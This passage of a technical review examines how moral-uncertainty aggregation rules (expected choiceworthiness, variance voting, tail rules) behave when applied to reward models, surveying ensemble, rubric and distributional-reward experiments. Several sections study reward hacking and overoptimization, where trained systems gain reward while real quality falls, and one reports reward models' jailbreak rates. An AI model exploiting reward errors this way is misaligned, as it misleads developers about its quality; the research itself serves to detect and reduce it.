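| A | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| B | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
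| C | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 | 0.14 | −0.28 |

C wins when the two versions are counted separately. The versions have a correlation of −0.5, so merging and rescaling them doubles their influence. Their average is (0.35, 0.35, −0.71), which rescaling turns into (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). With a credence of 0.6 in the merged theory, A and B tie for first place and C comes last, even though no one's credences have changed.

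The versions differ about A and B, but all of them rate C no higher than either. Averaging the versions cancels much of their disagreement, and rescaling magnifies what is left, which is their shared low rating of C. In this example, the rival's preferred option is chosen at any credence in the rival above 1/3 if the versions stay separate, but only above 1/2 if they are merged.

Equalizing the range, the average distance from the median or the average difference between pairs of options instead also doubles the merged theory's scores here. By any of these measures, averaging theories' scores never produces a spread larger than the average of their individual spreads.

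The effect is much smaller for theories that mostly agree. An and Du found correlations of 0.54 to 0.73 between theories' verdicts. If scores across options were correlated to the same degree, merging two theories would raise their combined influence by 8% to 14%. For near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95, the increase is about 1%. Broad headings that cover many views are a greater concern. Merging k equally weighted versions with pairwise correlation ρ multiplies their influence by √(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)), which approaches 1/√ρ as k grows. At a correlation of 0.54, the increase is up to 36%.

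### Whether to rescale before or after merging

When some of a person's theories are comparable and others are not, expected choiceworthiness depends on whether one merges the comparable theories before or after equalizing the spread. MacAskill and colleagues consider both orders.

The procedure they reject merges each group of comparable theories by MEC, rescales the result and then combines it with the remaining theories. They object that an option can win because the person gives up a theory that ranks it first. Suppose T1, with credence 4/9, only ranks the options, in the order A, B, C. T2 (2/9) scores them 20, 10 and 0, and T3 (3/9) scores them 0, 10 and 20. T2 and T3 are comparable, so the procedure merges them into one theory that slightly favours C. This theory has credence 5/9 and outweighs T1, so C wins. If the person then loses all credence in T2, T1 has 4/7 and T3 has 3/7, so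 A wins.

They very tentatively prefer to rescale a comparable group as a whole. This means pooling the scores that all its members give to the options and multiplying them by a single factor, so that the pooled variance equals that of each non-comparable theory. The members keep their own scores and credences. In the example with A, B and C, the six scores from the two versions already have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so nothing changes and C wins. C also wins if the versions are not comparable, since each then counts separately. Both results depend on the list showing both versions.

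A developer who uses this method should first shift each member's scores to a mean of 0, because adding a constant to one member's scores can otherwise change the pooled variance. The pool also needs credence weights, which MacAskill and colleagues do not mention. Suppose two comparable theories have equal credence and variances of 1 and 9. Without weights, the pooled variance is 5. If the second theory is entered as two exact copies that split its credence, the pooled variance rises to 6.33 and the group loses 11% of its influence. With credence weights, the pooled variance stays at 5.

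A harder problem is that a single entry may already combine two versions of a theory. If a developer writes one prompt for both versions and it returns the average of their scores, the list has no separate entries to pool, and rescaling produces the tie between A and B.

Factual uncertainty can also hide a merger, as an example from Christian Tarsney shows. T1 has credence 4/9 and scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0. T2 has credence 5/9. It gives the same scores in one state of the world, which has 2/5 of T2's credence, and the reverse scores in the other. T2's expected scores are therefore 8, 10 and 12. Rescaling stretches these to match T1's spread, and C wins. If the person then rules out the state in which T2 scores A highest, A wins. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively respond that one should average over theories and states of the world together, instead of averaging within each theory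 first. This would be difficult with reward models, because a model's single score for an answer may already be an average over possible outcomes.

### Counting options

The result of variance voting can also depend on how options are counted. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, T1 scores options A to D at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and T2 scores them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both theories have a variance of 54. If D is divided into two morally equivalent options, T1's variance becomes 59.2 and T2's 66.2, so rescaling reduces T2's influence relative to T1's. If T1 has 39% credence, D beats A by 13.42 to 13.12 with four options, but A wins by 1.66 to 1.65 with five options and the new scaling.

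Their solution is a measure that assigns each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. If A, B, C and D each have a size of 1/4, the two halves of D have 1/8 each. Weighting the scores by these sizes keeps both variances at 54.

They anticipate the objection that, if variance voting also has a counting problem, they can hardly criticise My Favourite Theory for having one. They reply that a measure solves the problem for options in a principled way, whereas they cannot see how one could solve the problem of individuating theories.

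This seems right for My Favourite Theory. Credences already form a measure over theories, since they add up to 1 and the versions of a split theory share its original credence. Splitting therefore doesn't affect a rule that adds credences up, as MEC does. My Favourite Theory instead picks the theory with the largest single credence, and under any measure, which theory has the largest share depends on how theories are divided. A rule that chose the option with the largest size would fail in the same way.

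Credence expresses how likely a theory is to be true, but an option's size has no such obvious meaning. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, which is the probability the person would give each option before seeing any evidence. They avoid current probabilities because these change as the person learns, which would change the theories' relative scaling. For a language model, a natural candidate is the probability that it generates each answer, since different wordings of the same advice would share that advice's total probability. But training changes these probabilities, so the same objection applies.

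The two works also disagree about which options to include when rescaling. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively rescale within each decision, since nobody could survey every possible option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to rescale across all the decisions a person might face. They prove that rescaling within each decision leads to cycles, and object that it prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others.

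### Variance voting in trained agents

Ecoffet and Lehman brought variance voting into reinforcement learning in 2021. They trained very small neural networks in grid versions of the trolley problem, with credence split between utilitarianism and deontology. A separate network for each theory estimated the long-run value of every action. Ecoffet and Lehman divided each theory's values by a spread averaged over all the situations the agent encountered, which let some situations matter more than others. The agent then took the action with the highest credence-weighted total. It diverted the trolley more readily as the number of people in the trolley's path grew, and it chose a compromise when one was available and the credences were close.

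They treated credences as fixed, set by the designer or a survey, and recommended merging comparable theories into a single "virtual" theory before rescaling the rest. MacAskill and colleagues rejected this order in 2020, and it produces the tie in the example with A, B and C. Bogosian's 2017 procedure, which Takeshita and colleagues adapted, also merges comparable theories before dividing by the standard deviation. Later work has replaced the small networks with language models but has not settled this question.

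Ecoffet and Lehman noticed a different counting problem. They considered giving each theory a voting budget equal to its credence, where a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. With 40% credence in deontology and 60% in utilitarianism, the votes are √0.4 = 0.63 and √0.6 = 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. If deontology splits into two versions that each have 20% credence and agree about the case, their votes total 2√0.2 = 0.89, and deontology wins. Splitting a theory into k equally credible versions that agree multiplies its total vote by √k. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore gave every theory the same budget and multiplied its votes by its credence, which removes the effect as long as the versions keep the original theory's preferences.

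They also found that adding a terrible option could change the agent's choice. In one environment, the agent could trigger a "doomsday" that scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Neither theory ever favoured it, but its presence often made the agent leave the trolley alone instead of diverting it. In a simplified example with a single decision, diverting the trolley scores −1 on both theories, and doing nothing scores −10 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology. Without doomsday, the agent diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than 50% credence. With doomsday, it needs more than 77%, because the extreme score takes up most of utilitarianism's allowed spread.

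A measure over options is little help here. If doomsday has a size of only 1% and the other two options share the rest equally, the threshold is still 75%. Measures prevent double-counting the same option, but a distinct option with an extreme score can still distort the scale.

### Where the credences come from

As the copies of D showed, MEC also depends on how theories are counted when each model gets equal weight, because the list then determines the credences. Suppose a developer has no opinion about which theory is true and spreads credence evenly over the entries. An act scores +3 on consequentialism and −3 on both deontology and virtue ethics, while refraining scores 0 on all three. With three entries, the act's expected choiceworthiness is (3 − 3 − 3)/3 = −1. If the developer instead lists consequentialism as act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism and prioritarianism, and all three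 score the act +3, the result is (9 − 6)/5 = 0.6. MEC now recommends the act, although the developer has no new reason to believe in consequentialism.

Spreading credence evenly over families of theories, and then over the versions within each family, would keep consequentialism at 1/3, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a family. Surveys are a more stable basis for credences, because their percentages don't change when a developer later subdivides an answer. A survey of philosophers supported Takeshita and colleagues' equal credences. But survey respondents choose from a list of theories, and a different list might divide their answers differently.

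The effects of even credence and rescaling can partly offset each other. Merging two of three entries reduces their combined credence from 2/3 to 1/2, which halves their weight relative to the third. Rescaling then multiplies their influence by √(2/(1 + ρ)). The two effects cancel at ρ = −0.5, so with even credences the options in the earlier example tie whether or not the versions are merged. For exact copies, the rescaling factor is 1, so their relative weight stays halved.

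### Doing without theories

If counting theories causes the trouble, one might try to do without theories, as Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in a 2020 article, *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*. In Carr's method, a person spreads credence over normative hypotheses of a particular type, which are less than full theories, and maximizes expected value across them. To illustrate the general idea, a person can hold credences about how bad fish suffering is compared with human suffering without deciding how many moral theories there are.

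Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the need to justify comparisons of value is not specific to theories, so Carr's method does not escape it. A simple calculation shows how this need can return. Suppose someone is evenly split on whether a fish's suffering matters as much as a human's or one tenth as much, and can spare either three fish or one human from the same pain. If the value for the human is fixed at 1, the expected value for each fish is 0.55, so sparing the fish has the higher expected value, 1.65 to 1. If the value for each fish is fixed at 1 instead, the value for the human is either 1 or 10, which averages 5.5, so sparing the human has the higher expected value, 5.5 to 3. The two calculations use the same credences and differ only in which value they hold constant between the hypotheses.

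Aboodi also argues that Carr's method can be used despite this problem. If the units are settled, the method has an advantage, because MEC gives the same result however finely one divides the possible values for fish. But if one spread credence evenly over a list of possible values, the result would depend on how the list was drawn up, just as it can with a list of theories.

### What tail rules add

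MEC and the tail rules share most of these difficulties. Both need scores in common units and weights that do not depend on how many entries someone wrote. The table compares how they behave when the list or the scores change.

| Change | MEC | Tail rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies share a view's credence | No effect | No effect |
| Every copy gets full weight | Can change the ranking | Can change it for the quantile and CVaR, often with fewer copies; no effect on the minimum |
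| Merging by weighted average on a common scale | No effect | Can change the ranking |
| Merging, then rescaling to equal spread | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |
| Multiplying one view's scores by a positive constant | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |
| Adding a constant to one view's scores | No effect on the ranking | Can change the ranking |

Even when the weights are right, tail rules need comparable levels as well as comparable units, which makes variance voting a poor source of scores for them. Subtracting each theory's mean doesn't change the ranking under MEC, because it affects every option equally, but under a tail rule it amounts to assuming that an average option is equally choiceworthy on every theory. Adding one terrible option would then change both the levels and the units.

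Tail rules are also sensitive to how much disagreement each entry averages away. For MEC, this matters only when something else goes wrong, such as rescaling after a merger. MacAskill and Ord say they are open to a risk-weighted version of MEC if risk-weighting is the right response to factual uncertainty. That version would lose MEC's immunity to merging.

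## Experiments with cautious aggregation of reward models

In most experiments with tail rules, which have nothing to do with ethics, researchers train several reward models for the same purpose and rely on the lowest scores to guard against any one model's mistakes. These models are near-duplicates by design. Fewer studies apply cautious rules to separate criteria, objectives or groups of people, which are more like a list of ethical views.

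### Ensembles of near-duplicates

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied cautious rules as a defence against overoptimization, in which a system's answers keep gaining reward while their real quality falls. To keep costs down, they measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. This model also labelled pairs of answers, and they trained five much smaller reward models on the same labelled data, varying only the random seed. In some runs, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among annotators.

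They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. In one test, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the ensemble picked the highest-scoring one. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimized, but the two cautious rules (the minimum and the variance penalty) didn't. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules stopped overoptimization only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

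Coste and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble. Four models did noticeably better than three, but five did about as well as four in most cases. *POETS* (2026) used an ensemble of policies, each of which implies its own reward function, and found no benefit from adding members beyond eight.

The variance penalty is a poor choice for moral views because it can rank an answer above one that every view scores higher, which the tail rules never do. With λ = 0.5, the setting that worked best when picking among sampled answers, the frank answer from the five-view example gets 7.8 − 0.5 × 5.76 = 4.92 and beats the guarded answer's 4. If each model has equal weight, listing deontology (D) twice lowers the frank answer's score to 3, so the guarded answer wins. Listing D eight times lowers it to 1, so the frank answer would lose to an answer that every view scores 2, even though no view scores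 the frank answer below 3.

### Members that share their errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether it matters if the reward models in an ensemble share their pretraining. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, which they could group into ensembles of five with either shared or different pretraining.

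On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, they used the largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and a bigger reward model compared the chosen summary with the original system's. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the average of five pretrained separately. The choice of aggregation rule mattered less, with the mean usually the best or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task.

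All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

However, the ensembles did not prevent flaws that every member rewarded. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers formatted as lists from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the data the reward models learned from, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

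A Bradley–Terry fit does not fix the level of a model's scores, which would make the minimum and the median across models meaningless. They therefore also added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This is reasonable for five models of the same thing, but for rival ethical views it has the same drawback as subtracting each theory's mean before applying a tail rule.

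### Why an ensemble is less cautious than its size suggests

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, quantify the effect of shared errors. Suppose J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has the same variance as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. The next table shows this effective size.

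| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

The effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the corresponding limit on accuracy. If each model alone is right 84% of the time, its formula gives 98.7% accuracy for five independent models but only 90.2% for five with a correlation of 0.5. However many models with that correlation are combined, accuracy can't exceed 92.1%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the results of training on an average of n reward models converge, at a rate of 1/√n, to those of training on the average model that the process would produce, which may itself be biased.

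Searching over many answers makes the remaining error more harmful, because the search finds the answers that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that when the ensemble picks the best of K answers, its expected overrating is at most √(2v ln K), apart from a constant offset. If the errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the ensemble's error. For the best of 12,500 answers, this limit is 4.3 standard deviations for a single model, 4.2 for five models with a correlation of 0.9, and 1.9 for five independent models.

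These formulas describe the mean, but tail rules also fail to correct errors that all the models share. If a shared error adds 2 points to every model's score for list-formatted answers, it also raises the lowest score by 2 points, however many models there are. Taking the minimum guards only against the models' individual errors, which also tend to lower the minimum as models are added. A larger ensemble can therefore give answers lower scores in general without correcting the shared error.

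Measuring disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab point out that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. A developer therefore needs some outside check. If five prompts for deontology run on the same language model and all approve of an answer, their agreement is only slightly better evidence of what deontology implies than one prompt's approval, but equal weight per model would still give them five votes.

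### Variance-aware training

An ensemble whose members share most of their parameters can still make training more predictable. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on about 50,000 preference pairs and found that they gave noticeably different scores to the same answer. To save computation, the ten models shared the same frozen lower layers. According to the appendix of the 2025 version, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the ten final layers have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on top of a shared model with about 2 billion.

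In that version, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) used the variance of the ten scores during training. Reinforcement learning normally penalizes a system for moving away from its original answers. They multiplied this penalty by the variance, so the system changes less where the reward models disagree. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with this method and 80 with the ordinary one, then scored the results with a larger reward model. The variance of the average reward across the 80 copies was 0.012 with the new method and 0.076 with the ordinary one. The mean was 0.34 with the new method and 0.31 with the ordinary one, but this difference is not statistically significant.

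They repeated the comparison with two newer models. The reward models were general language models that returned a range of scores for each answer. Caution reduced the variance of training outcomes by a factor of 2.5 to 9, again without a significant change in the mean. A limitation of using ten final layers on one shared model is that they can't reveal errors in the shared part.

### Low quantiles of answers and low quantiles of models

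A low quantile over a system's answers can differ from a low quantile over reward models. Suppose a system gives answers A and B equally often, and two reward models have equal weight. The first scores A at 2 and B at 8, and the second scores A at 8 and B at 2. If the developer averages the models' scores for each answer first, both answers get 5, so every quantile over the system's answers is 5. If the developer instead takes a low quantile over the models for each answer, both answers get 2.

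Much recent work with CVaR and quantiles, including *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, applies them to the distribution of a system's answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) takes an existing reward model and trains the system to improve the average reward of its worst outputs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) controls a weighted set of quantiles of the harm score over a system's outputs. It reports less harmful answers than an earlier method that controls the average, with competitive helpfulness. In these methods, the list of views matters only if the score for each answer combines several views. In the example, adding a second copy of the first view under equal weight would change the averages to 4 for A and 6 for B, which would change the quantiles over answers.

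*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du et al., 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a developer choose a quantile of the answer distribution and specify how much it should improve. The developer can also set targets for several reward dimensions at once, such as the worst 5% of answers on helpfulness and the worst 1% on safety. Training adds terms to the reward to enforce these targets. In conversation and code-generation tasks, this significantly improved quality in the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance.

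With several dimensions, counting matters again, though exact copies have no effect if each dimension has its own target and training enforces every target exactly. A copy then adds a requirement that the system already meets, so the best achievable system stays the same, whatever weights the dimensions have. Adding near-duplicates would tighten the requirements slightly. Merging two dimensions would loosen them, because a good score on one could then make up for a bad score on the other.

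### A low quantile over hidden differences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies a low quantile to disagreement about a single answer. It uses a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which standard lay behind each choice. The paper's method therefore predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, either as a normal distribution or as probabilities for a fixed set of scores. A developer can then rank answers by the 0.01 quantile instead of the average.

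The experiments tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of harmless questions for which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that annotators judged more helpful.

| Reward model trained on both standards | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
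|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile more than halved the jailbreak rate of the last model without reducing helpfulness accuracy. These results cover only the reward models' preferences, not the behavior of a system trained on them.

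In this method, a view's weight is its share of the comparisons. Describing the annotators as one group or several therefore makes no difference, but collecting more data from people who share a view has the same effect as copying that view when each model gets equal weight. At a level of 0.01, the extra data has little effect. If two standards each supply half the data and the model recovers their scores exactly, the 0.01 quantile is the lower score. It would change only if one standard had at least 100 times as many comparisons as the other.

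Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that an ordinary reward model trained on mixed comparisons ranks answers by Borda count rather than by the average of the underlying scores. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer chosen at random. In their example, most students using a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, while the poorer students would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Including the grant has the higher average value, but the reward model learns to leave it out. Merging two ethical views by pooling their comparisons can therefore change the ranking even under MEC, because the merged score is not the weighted average that MEC's immunity requires.

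In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) predicts a separate distribution of scores for each attribute of an answer, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A system trained to avoid low scores gave fewer extremely bad answers than one trained on the average score. But the method combines attributes by averaging their quantiles at each level. If D were certain to score the frank answer 3 and the other four views were certain to score it 9, every combined quantile would be 7.8, and D's low score would not appear in the tail. The method is therefore cautious about uncertainty within each attribute but averages across attributes, as MEC does across theories.

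### Worst-case rules across criteria and groups

Other studies take the minimum, or something close to it, over scores that measure different things. In *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start with equal weights on all reward functions and repeatedly shift weight towards those with low scores. They trained GPT-2 on everyday dialogue with two, three and four reward functions. A rival method that sets a threshold for each function became unstable with three, and only their method remained stable with four. GPT-4 compared replies in 50 dialogues and preferred their method's in 66%, the threshold method's in 22%, and the fixed-weight method's in 10%.

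Peak performance was lower with three reward functions than with two, which Li and colleagues attribute to a possible conflict between objectives. The first and third functions both score word overlap, so the set of three was partly redundant. However, each addition changed both the number of functions and what they measured, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Worst-group rules are also common in work on disagreement between users. MaxMin-RLHF fits a reward model to each group of users and trains the system to raise the lowest group reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as the standard approach to fairness between groups, and extends it by letting the groups' reward models learn from what their preferences have in common. Listing a group twice doesn't change the minimum, but dividing a group can. Suppose one group's average score for an answer is 4, and another's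 is 5 because half its members give the answer 2 and half give it 8. The minimum is 4 with these two groups, but splitting the second group into those halves lowers it to 2.

Montero and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of rules. They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, each with its own list of 5 to 17 criteria, and a language model judged whether an answer met each criterion. They combined the results with a soft minimum, which is the entropic rule from earlier with equal weights and parameter k. During training, they raised k from 0.5 to 2 to make the rule more cautious. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, averaged over five runs. The first number in each cell is for the best checkpoint and the second is for the end of training.

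| Model size | One overall score | Mean of criteria | Soft minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.180 / 0.136 |
| 7 billion | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.190 / 0.041 |
| 14 billion | 0.242 / 0.143 | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.254 / 0.217 | 0.243 / 0.157 |

The soft minimum did better than the mean at every size, mainly by preventing a collapse late in training. The strict minimum was less reliable. Some of these gaps are uncertain, because final scores varied a lot between runs, and Montero and colleagues chose k using results from the same medical task. In a separate test with only two reward signals, all the rules had similar accuracy.

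The first column is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a merger. The judge gave each answer a single overall score instead of a verdict on each criterion. At 7 billion parameters, this did about as well at the end of training as the soft minimum over separate criteria. However, the single score changed both the grouping and the aggregation rule, so the result doesn't show the effect of merging alone.

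Montero and colleagues also replaced one criterion's verdicts with coin flips. That criterion then had 1.19 times an equal share of influence under the soft minimum and 2.10 times under the strict minimum. A reward model that misrepresents an ethical view could likewise gain influence by giving low scores at random.

They note that the right value of k depends on the number of rewards. This is because the soft minimum of M criteria can exceed the true minimum by up to (ln M)/k. At k = 2, this is 0.80 for 5 criteria and 1.42 for 17, so the same k can be less cautious when there are more criteria.

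Their method also standardizes each criterion across the answers sampled for a question, which can remove information that a tail rule depends on. If the guarded and frank answers are the only two, D's scores of 4 and 3 become +1 and −1, and every other view's 4 and 9 become −1 and +1. The two answers then tie under the strict minimum. The soft minimum picks whichever answer more models prefer, so with equal weight per model, D must appear five times for the guarded answer to win. On the original scores with k = 1, three times would be enough. Montero and colleagues sampled 16 answers per medical question, so the effect is less crude in their experiments.

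### An experiment on the grouping of ethical views

None of these experiments uses a fixed set of ethical views and varies only how the list divides them, and no published study seems to have done so. The first stage of such an experiment would take little compute because it requires no training. A researcher could take the 680 scenarios from An and Du, add two views to their three, generate 16 answers per scenario and have one reward model per view score every answer, for a total of 680 × 16 × 5 = 54,400 scores. To make scores comparable across reward models, every model would need the same explicit description of what each score means.

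The researcher would then change the list in several ways and record how often the top-ranked answer changes:

- **Exact copies.** Add copies of one view at a time, up to about ten, and repeat this for each of the five views. This requires no new scores.
- **Near-duplicates.** Replace the copies with reworded prompts for the same view, and run some of them on a different language model to reduce shared errors.
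- **Mergers.** Replace two views with their weighted average, and separately with a new model built from a broader prompt.

Each list would need to be tested with both credence weighting and equal weight per model. The rules to compare are MEC, the minimum, and the lower quantile and CVaR with α at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The α levels have to suit the length of the list. With only An and Du's three views, each would start with a third of the weight, so at α = 0.25 the quantile and CVaR would already equal the minimum, and adding copies of the only view that objects to an option could not change either value.

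The proofs already settle some of the results, so we can use those results to check the software. For example, if exact copies changed the top answer under credence weighting, the software would contain a mistake. We can't predict from the proofs how often rankings change on realistic questions, because that depends on how close the best answers are to one another. If the top answer changed in 5% of the 680 scenarios, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one.

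A second stage would train systems on a few of the lists to see whether changes in ranking change behaviour. It would need several runs per list, including repeated runs with an unchanged list to measure ordinary variation. In Montero and colleagues' experiments, the final scores of five runs with the same settings had a standard deviation of up to 0.117, larger than many of the differences between rules.

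## Overlapping criteria: measurements and tests of remedies

Developers who train systems on written criteria have already met the counting problem, although their criteria are about good answers and not about ethics. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to one question. A language model, called the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

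Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Rubric rewards are the tested method most similar to principle-specific reward models, because each criterion gets its own verdict and the criteria often overlap. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. One question asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria concern the upper age limit. They require the answer to note that the injury is rare after age 5, explain why, and have a separate section on the limit.

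Most of this research uses weighted averages, but with pass/fail verdicts we can work out what carries over to tail rules. Suppose an answer fails criteria with total weight q. Its average is 1 − q. Its CVaR at level α is 1 − q/α if q is below α, and 0 otherwise. CVaR therefore ranks answers as the average does, except that it ties answers that fail α or more of the weight. Weights that improve the average's ranking should generally improve CVaR's too, apart from those ties. The minimum ignores weights, so reweighting can't improve it. With graded scores, CVaR follows the average less closely because it also depends on how low the lowest scores are.

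An average score can stay high when an answer fails one important criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics written by experts and calculated how much of the score an answer could keep after failing one criterion that most of a simulated expert panel considered essential. In the worst case for each rubric, the answer kept 95% of the score on average. Under CVaR at α = 0.25, failing a criterion with 5% of the weight would lower the score by 20% instead of 5%.

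### How much criteria overlap

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former consultants grade 210 reports by three AI research agents. The graders scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria: accuracy of facts, rigour of analysis, relevance, correct execution and format. An experienced consultant had revised the criteria to avoid overlap. Correlations between the criteria still ranged from 0.45 (accuracy and format) to 0.74 (accuracy and execution), with a mean of about 0.60. Asthana and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two or three underlying factors, but they have not yet run a formal factor analysis.

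The formula for the effective size of an ensemble gives a lower number:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5

The formula measures how much averaging helps, while a factor count is the number of distinct patterns in the scores, including weak ones.

The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which add up to 5, make the difference clearer by showing how much of the variation lies along each of five independent directions. The largest is about 3.4, or 68% of the total, and 5/3.4 gives the formula's 1.5. Another common measure, the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, gives 2.0. The rule of thumb of counting only eigenvalues above 1 gives one factor. There is some sign of a second factor, and less of a third. Accuracy, rigour and execution correlate at 0.62 to 0.74 with one another, and relevance and format correlate at 0.66, while the average correlation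 between the two groups is 0.54.

Whether low scores coincide matters more for a tail rule. The benchmark's strict score is zero if any criterion scores zero, so it is similar to the minimum.

| Agent | Reports with a zero (of 70) | Zeros in total | Points lost to the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 7 | 35 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 74 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 62 | 11.7 |

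The seven failed o3 reports got a zero on all five criteria, so the strict rule would have failed them even if the list had contained only one of those criteria. Claude's 29 failed reports had about two zeros each. Accuracy alone would have failed 22 of them, and the other seven failed only because the list scored other qualities separately. A single correlation for all 210 reports does not show this difference.

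Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured overlap by hiding one verdict on an answer and predicting it from the answer's other verdicts. Given one answer that met the hidden criterion and one that didn't, the prediction ranked the one that met it higher 65.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria therefore overlapped but were far from duplicates. Even so, training on a carefully chosen half of the criteria gave a score within 0.1 points of ordinary training on all of them.

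The closest measurements for ethical views are An and Du's correlations between three frameworks. The effective number of frameworks is 1.3 by the averaging formula and 1.6 by the eigenvalue measure. The same language model reasoned for all three frameworks, so some of the agreement may come from the model rather than the theories.

### Weighting by importance

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how overlapping criteria can distort an average. In its example, one answer explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours. Another covers less but scores higher because it makes a recommendation, which meets three overlapping criteria. If the list has one criterion for benefits, one for drawbacks and three for the recommendation, all with equal weight, the first answer scores 2/5 and the second 3/5. With only one criterion for the recommendation, the first would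 win by 2/3 to 1/3. Under CVaR at α = 0.5, the second answer likewise wins by 0.2 to 0 with five criteria, and the first wins by 0.33 to 0 with three.

As a remedy, they ask a language model which of two criteria matters more for the question, for every pair and in both orders. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. The final weights are the principal eigenvector of the resulting table of ratios, and they reproduce the ratios exactly if the ratios are consistent. If the ratios are too inconsistent, the model compares the pairs again.

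One test compared the weights on six sets of paired answers with known preferences, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Average accuracy across the six sets was 73.0% with equal weights and 75.7% with importance weights. A rival method that reduces the weights of correlated criteria reached 74.7%, so discounting overlap alone achieved more than half of the gain. The comparison somewhat favours importance weighting, because its settings were chosen separately for each benchmark. Both methods also produced better systems than equal weights in most training tests.

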